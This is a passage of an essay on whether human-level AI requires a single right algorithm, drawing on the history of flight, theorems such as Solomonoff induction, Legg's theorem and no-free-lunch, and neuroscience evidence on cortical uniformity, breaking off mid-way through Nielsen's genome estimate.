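To reach a low orbit, a rocket needs enough thrust to change its speed by about 9,400 metres per second, including losses to gravity and drag. A single-stage rocket with an exhaust speed of 1,000 metres per second, roughly what gunpowder might give, would have to weigh 12,000 times as much at launch as when its fuel ran out. At 3,000 metres per second, which liquid fuels can reach, the ratio is about 23. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926, and the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957.

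People who say that AI needs a theory first can cite spaceflight, and those who disagree can cite the airplane. Inventors could learn more by trial with airplanes than with spacecraft. The Wrights could make a poor glider slightly better and see the improvement the same afternoon, whereas nobody would have reached orbit by gradually improving fireworks. AI research has so far been more like the Wrights' work, since a slightly better program usually gets slightly better results. But the Wrights also had Newton's laws, and AI researchers have no agreed equivalent.

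### How separate the routes were

Balloons developed almost independently of other aircraft, but steerable airships, like airplanes, needed light engines. *The Vertical Type*, a chapter from an old history of aviation, mentions what was apparently the only airship to use steam, and explains that a boiler with its water and fuel was too heavy for both airships and airplanes. Helicopters needed light engines even more. Rockets did not use piston engines, but liquid-fuel rockets became possible only after industry learned to make liquid oxygen in quantity in the 1890s.

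The figures for the 1,000 kg load show why airplanes came before helicopters. The airplane needs 33 watts per kilogram of total weight and the ideal helicopter needs 69. The Wrights' 1903 engine produced 12 horsepower and weighed 180 pounds, according to *1903 Engine*, a page on a website about the brothers. That is about 110 watts per kilogram of engine. An engine with the same power for its weight would make up 30 per cent of the airplane's weight but 63 per cent of the helicopter's, leaving little for the rotor, frame, fuel and pilot. With a modern engine that produces 1,000 watts per kilogram, the shares are 3 and 7 per cent.

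The number of workable routes to flight grew as engines improved. Something similar may be true of AI if more computing power makes clumsier designs workable. In that case, the designs' chances of success would not be independent. If three designs for human-level AI all depend on the same amount of cheap computing, a shortage would delay all three.

### Engines and bird muscle

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo bases an argument about AI on the history of engines. He imagines an optimist of the late 1800s who thinks an engine's power-to-weight ratio matters most, and who expects flying machines within a few years of engines matching bird muscles. A pessimist replies that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. Kokotajlo's modern optimist makes much the same argument about neural networks, with size and training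 time in place of engine power. This optimist expects human-level AI soon after people can train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime.

Before he had the figures, Kokotajlo guessed that the first optimist would be right. His research assistant then collected data on historical engines. The engines' power-to-weight ratio rose over time, and powered flight came around when it matched that of bird muscle.

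His main conclusion is that the brain being complex, efficient and poorly understood is almost no evidence against human-level AI arriving soon, although this is a common argument. Suppose a very simple network ten times the size of a brain would be enough. Human brains would still look as they do, because a brain that large would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so evolution would favour clever ways to save space. A good objection must identify a feature of the brain and show both that AI needs it and that researchers won't find it soon. Birds, for instance, use energy far more efficiently than airplanes, but airplanes can fly without that efficiency.

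This seems right. It removes a reason to think that only a brain-like design will work, but it doesn't show that a simple design exists.

Kokotajlo himself calls the match between engines and muscle weak evidence about AI because it is a single case. He also admits that his data are incomplete, that many of the steam figures include the whole locomotive, and that the muscle figure comes from one species of bird. But he says that doubling or halving the muscle figure would not change the overall picture.

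The allowance for a factor of two is necessary. *Birds repurpose the role of drag and lift*, a study of small parrots on short flights between perches, reports that their flight muscles produce 211 watts per kilogram, give or take 69. *Adaptations for extremely high muscular power output* reports about 400 for quail taking off to escape danger, the highest figure yet measured. Other engines of the period varied even more. When the engineer Octave Chanute introduced Wilbur Wright's 1901 lecture, he recalled that the lightest steam engines had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower 15 years earlier. By 1901 gas engines weighed as little as 12½. The American astronomer Samuel Langley, the Wrights' best-funded rival, had an engine that weighed only 2.4 pounds per horsepower. Google Arts & Culture describes it as the best in the world until 1906.

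| Source of power | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Steam engine that Cayley proposed in 1809, without fuel or water | about 17 |
| Lightest steam engines, about 1886 | 27 |
| Gas engines, 1901 | 110–130 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 110 |
| Parrotlet flight muscle | 211 |
| Quail flight muscle, the highest measured | about 400 |
| Langley's engine, 1903 | about 670 |

The first airplane therefore flew with an engine about half as powerful for its weight as a parrotlet's muscles. The Wrights would have accepted as little as 66 watts per kilogram, since they had asked manufacturers for 8 to 10 horsepower from an engine under 200 pounds, according to NASA's *Powered Aircraft (1903–1905)*. Matching bird muscle was a rough guide to when airplanes would fly, but flight did not physically require it.

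Cayley's case shows that a forecaster can pick the right variable and still be wrong by almost a century by measuring it badly. He named the same variable in 1809, when he wrote that flight needed only an engine with more power for its weight than animal muscle. He was right about that, but he expected practical flight "soon", and it took 94 years. He had compared his engine with the weight of a whole man, but by modern measurements it would have had less than a tenth of the power of an equal weight of bird muscle. Anyone estimating how much computing a brain does could make the same mistake.

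### Control

Culick thinks that the Wrights' greatest achievement was control, and that recent engines had "practically solved" the problem of power before they started. The Wrights controlled roll (tilting from side to side) by twisting the wings, pitch (nose up and down) with a small movable surface in front, and yaw (nose left and right) with a rudder. Most of their rivals were trying to build aircraft that would be stable by themselves, and had given little thought to how a pilot would turn one. NASA's *Unpowered Aircraft* describes the Wrights' 1902 glider, which had no engine, as the first aircraft with active control on all three axes.

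The Wright brothers also saw control as the main problem at the time. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people already knew how to build good enough wings and engines, and that once they could balance and steer, "all other difficulties are of minor importance". He mentioned an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself off the ground but that nobody could balance or steer, almost certainly the steam-powered one Hiram Maxim built in the 1890s. Hobbs reports in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971) that the Wrights regarded the engine as secondary and put off getting one. When they couldn't buy the engine they wanted, they built it in six weeks.

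Langley had a much better engine than the Wrights. His small steam-powered model had flown 3,300 feet without a pilot in 1896, and he enlarged its design for the full-size version. Smithsonian magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* (2021) describes how the full-size aircraft collapsed and fell into the Potomac River in October 1903, and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew. Its controls were poor, but its structure was also too weak for the greater loads on a larger aircraft. Langley's failure proves that a superb engine was not enough, but it doesn't prove that poor control was the reason he failed, since the machine never flew long enough for anyone to steer it.

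Kokotajlo argues that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane, but engines determined the decade. Culick, who admires the Wrights greatly, also thinks somebody else would have done it without them. Yet people could have worked on control much earlier, since a glider needs only wood, cloth and a hill, and Cayley was already flying one in 1809. Chanute's introduction suggests why so few did: engineers who looked into flight soon decided that no engine was light enough, and avoided the subject. Better engines probably brought the airplane closer partly by making control worth working on. If so, Kokotajlo is right about the decade, though the airplane also required a way to control it, which better engines could not provide.

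He later found a mistake in his own example of how extra power makes design easier. He had imagined a crude U-shaped craft with rotors at its tips and its weight low down, driven by engines 100 times as powerful for their weight. But putting the weight low doesn't keep such a craft upright, because when it tilts, the thrust tilts with it. In a self-review added to *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he stands by the argument but says the error made him take more seriously the idea that AI researchers are missing important insights.

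Kokotajlo wanted someone to study more inventions with natural counterparts, to see whether flight is typical. Nuclear fusion suggests it may not be. Experiments have reached several times the temperature of the Sun's core, but no fusion power station supplies electricity. But the Sun may be a poor comparison, because each cubic metre of it gives off very little heat and a power station needs far more.

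## What mathematics says about a universal learner

The best case for a single right algorithm comes from mathematics. It is possible to define one procedure that would learn any pattern a computer can generate, but no computer can run that procedure.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff proposed the procedure in 1964. To predict the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, it considers every computer program that would print the sequence so far, and it trusts short programs more than long ones. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(p), so each extra bit halves the weight. The total weight behind a sequence x is

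M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

and the predicted probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101 and only two programs fit it. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, so the next digit would be 0. A 20-bit program prints 01 five times and then prints 1 forever, so the next digit would be 1. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the probability of a 0 is 99.9 per cent.

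This method, called Solomonoff induction, makes few mistakes. Suppose it always guesses the likelier symbol. Each time it guesses wrong, it drops the programs that predicted that symbol, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below the weight of the program that generates the sequence. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total weight can halve at most 1,000 times, so the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

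In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His ideal agent, now known as AIXI, chooses its action at step k by planning ahead to step m:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

Here a is an action, and x is what the agent perceives after it, including a reward r. The round brackets show what each maximum or sum runs over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly these perceptions, so each q is a possible explanation of how the world works. The agent multiplies this combined weight by the total reward, adds up the results over everything it might perceive, and picks the action with the highest total, assuming it will also act as well as possible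 later.

Neither method is computable. To find M(x), one must know which programs will eventually print x. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether such a program will ever finish. Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the calculation possible but not practical, because there are more than 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, about the length of 13 typed characters.

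With unlimited computing power, one short procedure would be enough for general intelligence, without specialised parts. Salamon and colleagues estimate that such a learner would fit in 100 lines of Python. This is consistent with Goertzel's claim that many parts are necessary only when computing power is limited. *The New AI* (2003) argues that researchers neglected this theory because it seemed to need too much computing power to be usable, and reports progress on versions that computers can run. One of them, though still a long way from human-level AI, learned to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks.

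### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, concluded in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no simple predictor that computers *can* run is almost as general.

The proof starts by constructing, for any computable predictor, a sequence in which every symbol is the opposite of the one predicted. For example, if a predictor starts with 0 and after that always predicts that the last symbol will repeat, it gets every symbol wrong on the simple alternating sequence 101010…. The program that generates such a sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions to flip its output, so the sequence can't be much more complex than the predictor.

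"Complex" has an exact meaning here. The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Legg counts a predictor as able to learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. His theorem is that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that does not depend on n. The reason is that p can't learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity above n, and p must be about as complex as the sequence or more so.

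Predictors this powerful do exist, and Legg describes one only slightly more complex than n. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel, but it needs to have built in the number of those programs that go on printing forever, which it could not learn by watching the sequence.

Legg's second result is that we can't identify the most powerful predictors mathematically. Suppose that, for some large n, someone could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then check all possible proofs in order until it found one of this kind, and print the predictor. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. But any such predictor has a complexity of about n or more, which is too complex for a short program to print, so no such proof exists for large enough n. Legg puts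 the threshold at around 1,000 bits, less than the length of a text message, and concludes that beyond some point very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment. The Wright brothers' work on stability was experimental for a different reason, since they lacked a theory that others later found.

Legg's theorem counts less against a simple algorithm for intelligence than it seems to, because K(p) measures the predictor's complexity before it receives any data, and a short program can become complex by learning. For example, a program that looks for a repeating block and continues it can be very short. If the block is a million random bits, the program must get a million bits of information from the sequence before it can predict the rest. Similarly, the code that trains a large language model is tiny compared with the model's billions of weights, and most of the information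 in those weights comes from text.

The sequences that require a complex predictor are also extremely hard to compute. Legg shows that one small, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose generating program, from some point on, always reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. A sequence outside this class is, in his words, "practically impossible to compute". For n = 300, 2ⁿ is already far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

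The small predictor is far too slow to be practical, though. To predict the symbol after the 50th, it runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in all. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 160,000 years.

The version of the theorem most relevant to AI may be the one about speed. Legg points out that his argument also works for measures of complexity that count computing time, because flipping a prediction takes almost no time. So any learner fast enough to use will always mispredict some patterns that can be generated almost as quickly as it runs. No practical learner is therefore universal, and supporters of the single-algorithm view have to hope that the patterns their algorithm misses seldom matter to people.

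### The no-free-lunch theorem

A better-known result appears to rule out even that hope. If three points each have a label of 0 or 1, there are eight possible labellings. A learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. Learner A guesses that the third label is the same as the second, and learner B guesses that it is different.

| First two labels | Labellings that fit | A is right if the labelling is | B is right if the labelling is |
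|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000 or 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010 or 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100 or 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110 or 111 | 111 | 110 |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases. Any other learner would be too, because whatever the first two labels are, exactly two labellings fit them, and these disagree about the third point. In 1996 David Wolpert proved this for any number of points. Every learner, including the best neural network, gets 50 per cent of the unseen points right on average across all possible labellings, the same as random guessing.

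The average in this theorem gives every labelling the same weight, though people often cite the theorem as a reason to build a special learner for each kind of problem. Suppose instead that the three points are neighbours on a map, the labels mark rain, and the second and third points have the same weather 90 per cent of the time. Learner A is then right 90 per cent of the time and learner B 10 per cent.

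Almost all the labellings in Wolpert's average are also random noise. A program can be shorter than the list of labels it produces only if the list has a pattern, and few lists do. At most about one list in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The theorem therefore mainly shows that no algorithm can learn to predict labels that are as random as coin flips.

### What real data have in common

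Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data from very different fields are alike in having low complexity. One learner with a bias towards simple explanations could then work for many problems.

To show that real data are compressible, they used trained networks to compress the labels of photographs and of tables of records. If a network predicts most labels correctly, the network and a short list of corrections can replace the labels. This took far less space for most of the data sets they tried, even counting the network itself, whereas random labels could almost never be compressed that much.

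Goldblum and colleagues then deliberately tested convolutional networks on data they weren't designed for. They took tables of data on topics such as flight delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained the networks on the pictures. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is false for these pictures. The networks still did well, and the researchers calculated that a general preference for simple solutions was enough to explain almost all of the networks' success on new data.

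Language models are also biased towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the formula got longer, much as in Solomonoff's weighting, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, produced simple sequences far more often than chance would.

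These experiments are a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, and they support a shared principle more than a single algorithm. Convolutional networks and transformers are both biased toward simplicity, so an engineer can't use that bias to choose between them. The convolutional networks did well on tables, but that doesn't show they were the best choice.

Simplicity also depends on the programming language. A pattern that takes one command in one language may take a page in another. The choice of language changes the complexity of any sequence by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a huge data set but can determine the answer for a small one. People often learn from a handful of examples, so a learner that matched them would need the right language as well as a preference for short programs, and that language would itself be an inductive bias.

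Particular designs also can't handle some simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer does a fixed amount of computing for each piece of output, so it can't carry out some short algorithms in one go. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but the model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

Two of their other results make it harder to say what "one learner" means. They combined a small network that does well with little data and a large one that does well with a lot, added a penalty for using the large one, and found that the combination did well in both situations. They also considered a procedure that tries 100 million models on 20,000 test examples and keeps the best. They calculated that this model's score on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its score on the test examples. Each counts as one learner because a single procedure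 runs it from start to finish. But the first contains two architectures and the second could contain millions, so either might also satisfy someone who believes in many specialised designs.

### What is proved about sparse compositionality and genericity

A bias towards simplicity is a rather vague principle because it doesn't specify what kind of simplicity an engineer should look for. The most ambitious recent proposal, apart from the free energy principle (which treats perception and action as ways to reduce surprise), is Poggio and Gabrieli's pair of principles, sparse compositionality and genericity. They regard the first as a proven consequence of efficient computability and the second as a conjecture.

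*A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) defines the first property exactly. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it consists of parts that each take at most c inputs, where c is a small fixed number, and if the number of parts grows no faster than some power of d. For example, the product of eight numbers can be computed with seven multiplications of two numbers each.

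This property greatly reduces the size of the network needed. To approximate an ordinary smooth function of n inputs to within an error ε, standard methods need about ε^(−n/s) adjustable numbers, where s measures how smooth the function is. In *A Perspective* (2026), Poggio gives an example with 1,000 inputs, an error of 0.1 and s = 1, which requires about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers. If the function consists of two-input parts, a deep network with the same structure needs roughly 1,000 × 0.1⁻², or 100,000.

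*Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (Poggio and Fraser, 2024) states that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, where "efficiently" means that the running time grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Danhofer and colleagues prove this, and *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (Poggio, 2025) gives another version of the proof. At each step, a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one symbol, changes it and moves along. One can therefore draw the computation as a circuit with a layer for each step and at most three inputs to each gate. A small piece of neural network can replace each gate, so a short computation gives a network of manageable size.

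Poggio and Gabrieli's proof shows that a suitable deep neural network exists, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that deep networks are the right family of functions for learning from data. The proof derives the network from a circuit of ordinary logic gates, which represents the same function just as compactly. The argument supports using many layers with few connections to each part, which a logic circuit or a conventional program can also have.

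The proof also leaves open whether a learner could find the right network. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) puts this as "Existence is not emergence." Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge the limit and cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. Computers can encrypt a message quickly, so encryption with a fixed secret key is a compositionally sparse function. A learner that could efficiently learn every such function from examples could imitate the cipher without the key. So if secure ciphers are possible, no efficient learner can learn all compositionally sparse functions.

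Theorists have closed part of this gap. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of examples needed depends on how many inputs each part of the function has, not on how many the whole function has. Unlike earlier results, this one covers networks with far more weights than examples. But training may not find a good network even when there are enough examples to identify one. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) makes this criticism of earlier results, which give no guarantee for gradient descent or any other practical method.

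Networks learn more easily when the training data include intermediate steps. A network that sees only pairs of long numbers and their products has to discover multiplication all at once, whereas written-out long multiplication shows it many small steps that are each easy to learn. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that ordinary text contains many such steps, which may explain why language models learn to reason. If so, the abilities of today's AI come partly from the way people write, and not only from the learning algorithm.

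Genericity is meant to explain why gradient descent works even without such help. In the function y = x₁x₂x₃, with inputs that vary independently around zero, a small increase in x₁ makes no difference to y on average, because the product of the other two inputs is as likely to be negative as positive. Gradient descent works by making small changes, so it has little signal to follow at first. If each input is measured from a different starting point, so that the function becomes (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1)(x₃ + 1), the expanded form contains the terms x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which give each input a visible effect of its own. Poggio and Gabrieli conjecture that the functions people want to learn don't depend on a special choice of starting point, and so nearly always contain simple signals like these.

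*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) arrives at a similar condition for deep networks. Extra layers help when each layer uncovers a new simple signal that the next one can use. It is encouraging that two lines of theory agree on what would make learning easy, but their agreement doesn't show that most real problems meet the condition.

In the prologue to his draft book *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), Poggio now makes the stronger claim that both principles are "logical inevitabilities", although one chapter is still titled "More on Genericity Conjecture". He derives genericity from the assumption that the choice of coordinates makes no difference. Whether real learning problems satisfy that assumption is an empirical question, so "conjecture" seems the better word.

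Sparse compositionality leads to a testable prediction. Poggio expects that engineers could delete most of the weights in certain layers of a transformer with little loss, because each part of the computation should need only a few inputs. He mentions reports of language models that kept working after losing up to 99 per cent of their weights. These reports fit the theory, but a network might also keep working because many of its weights duplicate one another.

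He is more cautious about brains, because emotions, drives and the regulation of the body may not be efficiently computable. If they are not, the principle would not cover them, but it might still cover language and reasoning, which matter more for human-level AI.

### Competent agents contain a model of their world

A different kind of theorem starts from what an agent can do, however it is built. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model is a set of estimates of how likely a given action in a given situation is to lead to a given result.

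The proof is a method for extracting these estimates from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Suppose a robot's push opens a door 70 per cent of the time. A researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve either by having the door open at most k times in 50 pushes or by having it open more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these options. When k is 10, a competent robot will choose "more than k", and when k is 45 it will choose "at most k". It should switch when k is around 35, which is 70 per cent of 50.

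Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let n be the greatest number of steps in the goals, and let δ be the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so that δ = 0.1 means it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often. The error in each extracted estimate is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.10 of the truth if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and within 0.01 if it can handle 5,001 steps. Longer goals can make up for a much higher failure rate. An agent that achieves only 1 per cent of the best possible success rate on goals of 5,001 steps would still need a model about as accurate as that of an agent that achieves 90 per cent on goals of 51 steps.

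The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see its current state completely and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The real world doesn't meet these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Richens and colleagues tested their method on an agent that broke one of the assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agent failed completely at some goals, but the estimates they extracted from it were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

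One clear exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. It can act perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities, because it only has to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations because the world is its own best model. The theorem contradicts the idea that a very capable agent could avoid learning how its world works. But it shows only that this information is present in the agent's behaviour, and Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses a model to plan. Brooks could accept the theorem and still build robots without a separate component that represents the world.

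They also think their result favours architectures with an explicit world model, since nobody can avoid learning one. This doesn't follow so easily, because if every capable agent ends up with a model anyway, an engineer could just as well train an agent without an explicit one and let the model form by itself. The term "world model" is also very broad. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to models that predict how a situation will change, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Two teams could therefore agree that a world model is necessary and build completely different machines.

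### An algorithm or a property of many algorithms

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are the only results here that specify a complete procedure, but nobody can carry it out. In practice they are standards that many different methods can approach. Legg's examples of general predictors that computers can run include the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, which looks for repeated strings and is the basis of many file-compression programs, and context tree weighting, which averages predictions based on longer and shorter stretches of the recent past. These two work quite differently from each other and from a neural network. The forum post *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that deep learning succeeds because it too searches for short programs that explain the data, and quotes the AI researcher Dan Selsam, who calls Solomonoff induction the "ideal intelligence". If the post is right, deep learning also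 approximates this ideal, but it need not be the only method that does so well.

Sparse compositionality is a property of the function to be learned, and a single function can have several sparse structures. For example, one can multiply four numbers as (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) or as x₁(x₂(x₃x₄)). Danhofer and colleagues list which structure a network will learn as an open question. Two networks could therefore both conform to the principle but compute the same answer in different ways.

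The world-model theorem holds for any sufficiently competent agent, regardless of its design or training, so it doesn't provide a method for building one. But like the law that covers both rockets and rotors, it can be used for calculation. A designer can work out how accurate an agent's world model must be for goals of a given length. The theorem doesn't show how much data or computing the agent would need to learn that model.

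These results rule out some designs. Networks with a single hidden layer would need impossibly many units for some functions that deeper networks handle easily. An agent that has learned nothing about the effects of its actions can't be reliable at long tasks. But many quite different designs avoid both problems, and no theorem so far shows that only one learning algorithm could produce human-level AI.

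## Evidence from brains and animals

If the human brain ran on one algorithm, that would show one is enough for human-level intelligence. Neuroscientists have looked for such an algorithm mainly in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which people need for seeing, planning and speaking.

### The case for one cortical algorithm

The cortex is a few millimetres thick, and almost everywhere its neurons lie in six layers. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it looks so uniform because every part of it performs the same operation on whatever signals reach it. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision only because its signals come from the eyes. His basic unit was a narrow column of roughly 100 neurons that runs through all the layers. Evolution could then have enlarged the human cortex by adding copies of a column that already worked.

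This is the one-cortical-algorithm hypothesis, on which the inventor Jeff Hawkins later based an AI research programme. Mountcastle did not establish what the shared operation is. In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) reported that neuroscientists still had no consensus about it.

If the hypothesis is right, a piece of cortex given new inputs will learn to process them. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur tested this in ferrets in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000). Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the cortex through separate relay stations in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The researchers operated on six ferrets one day after birth, cutting off the auditory station's usual input and destroying one of the places where nerve fibres from the eyes normally end. Some of those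 fibres then grew into the auditory station, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex through its ordinary connections. Eleven normal ferrets served as controls.

When the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns at different angles and recorded which patches of cortex became active. In normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to lines at a particular angle, and neurons that respond to similar angles lie together. The patches form a map with "pinwheels", points where the patches for all the angles meet.

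All four rewired ferrets that the researchers imaged had such a map in their auditory cortex. The neurons there were as selective for angle as those in normal visual cortex, but the map was less orderly, with larger patches and only 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal visual cortex. The sideways connections between neurons had also become more like those of visual cortex, but did not fully match them. The new input shaped much of the circuit, but the auditory cortex kept some of its own features.

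A companion experiment from the same laboratory tested whether such ferrets could see with their auditory cortex. The researchers rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets responded as they did to other lights. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that destroying the normal visual relay on that side made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex as well almost eliminated the response to light. The ferrets could make out stripes with their new vision, but not stripes as fine as those a normal ferret can see.

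### Differences between areas

Marcus and colleagues accept these results but doubt that they apply to the whole cortex. Vision and hearing both require recognising patterns in sensory signals, so the areas that handle them might share a circuit that the areas for planning or language lack. As of 2014, they knew of no published experiment that had successfully routed visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. The surgery also relied on chemical cues that guide growing nerve fibres, and the visual and auditory pathways share some of these cues.

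They also list many differences within the six-layered cortex. Spines are the tiny bumps where a neuron receives signals, and some neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many as those in the primary visual cortex. The motor cortex lacks a distinct fourth layer. Most excitatory connections in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen, which may help keep information in mind. Even within the area that handles a rodent's whiskers, some columns have two and a half times as many neurons as others.

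Marcus and colleagues therefore propose that the cortex has a varied set of basic computations, like the instructions of a microprocessor. Sensory areas might specialise in recognising patterns, motor areas in putting movements in order, and the prefrontal cortex in short-term storage and "variable binding". Variable binding means attaching a value to a placeholder, so that the same circuit can treat first "dog" and then "cat" as the subject of a sentence. They describe several rival theories of how neurons do this. In one, activity in a brain area works like an address in computer memory, selecting which other area to read or update. In another, the neurons that represent "subject" fire in step with those that represent "dog". They call their list of computations a preliminary guess.

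Differences in anatomy are good evidence that areas specialise, but weaker evidence that they use different algorithms. The layers of an artificial network can differ greatly in size and connections even when gradient descent trains them all. To refute Mountcastle, one would have to show that areas learn by different rules or do calculations that no common operation could produce. The differences in how connections strengthen come closest to refuting him.

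Marcus and colleagues also argued there was little evidence that a uniform architecture could handle language and abstract thought. This argument is much weaker now, because large language models do both and are built on transformers, which consist largely of copies of one block. The models' success shows that a repeated circuit can be enough for language, though the human cortex may still work differently.

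The cortex is also only part of the brain. It has about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, while the cerebellum has about 69 billion. The basal ganglia help select actions, and the hippocampus helps store memories of events. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can hardly form any new memories of this kind, even if their cortex is healthy. The cerebellum seems less essential to thought, since a few people born without one have learned to walk and talk, though late and imperfectly. So even if Mountcastle was right about the cortex, the brain as a whole is made up of different systems.

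### Whether cortex can take on new functions

Makin and Krakauer challenge the popular idea that the brain can reassign cortex to an entirely different job. They would accept this only if an area received a new kind of input, performed a computation it does not perform in a normal brain, and thereby helped to produce useful behaviour. The rewired ferrets come close, since their auditory cortex had both visual input and a new map of angles. But the behavioural tests never required the animals to distinguish between angles. To respond to a light, the auditory cortex may have needed only its existing general ability to detect a signal.

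Cats that are deaf from birth provide a more natural test. They are better than hearing cats at locating objects at the edge of their vision. When researchers temporarily switched off an area of the deaf cats' auditory cortex by cooling it, this advantage disappeared. The same area helps hearing cats locate sounds, so in deaf cats it was still used for locating things, but with information from vision instead of hearing. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, where signals from the ears first arrive, had no effect on the deaf cats' vision.

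Evidence from people is similar. One region of visual cortex distinguishes categories of objects by sight, and in blind people it does so by sound, with a similar pattern of activity. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts from children as old as 12 who were born with them. The children could see something immediately, which would be surprising if hearing and touch had taken over their visual cortex.

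If any patch of young cortex could learn any task, babies should recover well from strokes, but many are left with lifelong disabilities. Language sometimes recovers after damage to the left side of the brain because the right side takes over. Makin and Krakauer note that the right-side areas that take over are mirror images of the damaged ones and already contribute to language in healthy people.

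Their critique weakens the idea of endlessly flexible cortex more than it weakens Mountcastle's hypothesis. If every area performed the same operation, no area would need to learn a new one. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results by the similar basic circuits of visual and auditory cortex, which is Mountcastle's idea on a smaller scale. They think other areas have fixed and distinct functions, but those functions could come from either different connections or different algorithms, and switching an area off can't distinguish the two. According to a later review, *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, researchers still disagree about what should count as reorganisation.

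### Nielsen's estimate from the genome

Michael Nielsen approaches the question through genetics. However complicated the adult brain is, its inherited design has to fit into DNA. In an appendix to his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he estimates the size of that design in four steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million of roughly 3 billion base pairs.
2. Each base pair is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the difference amounts to 250 million bits.
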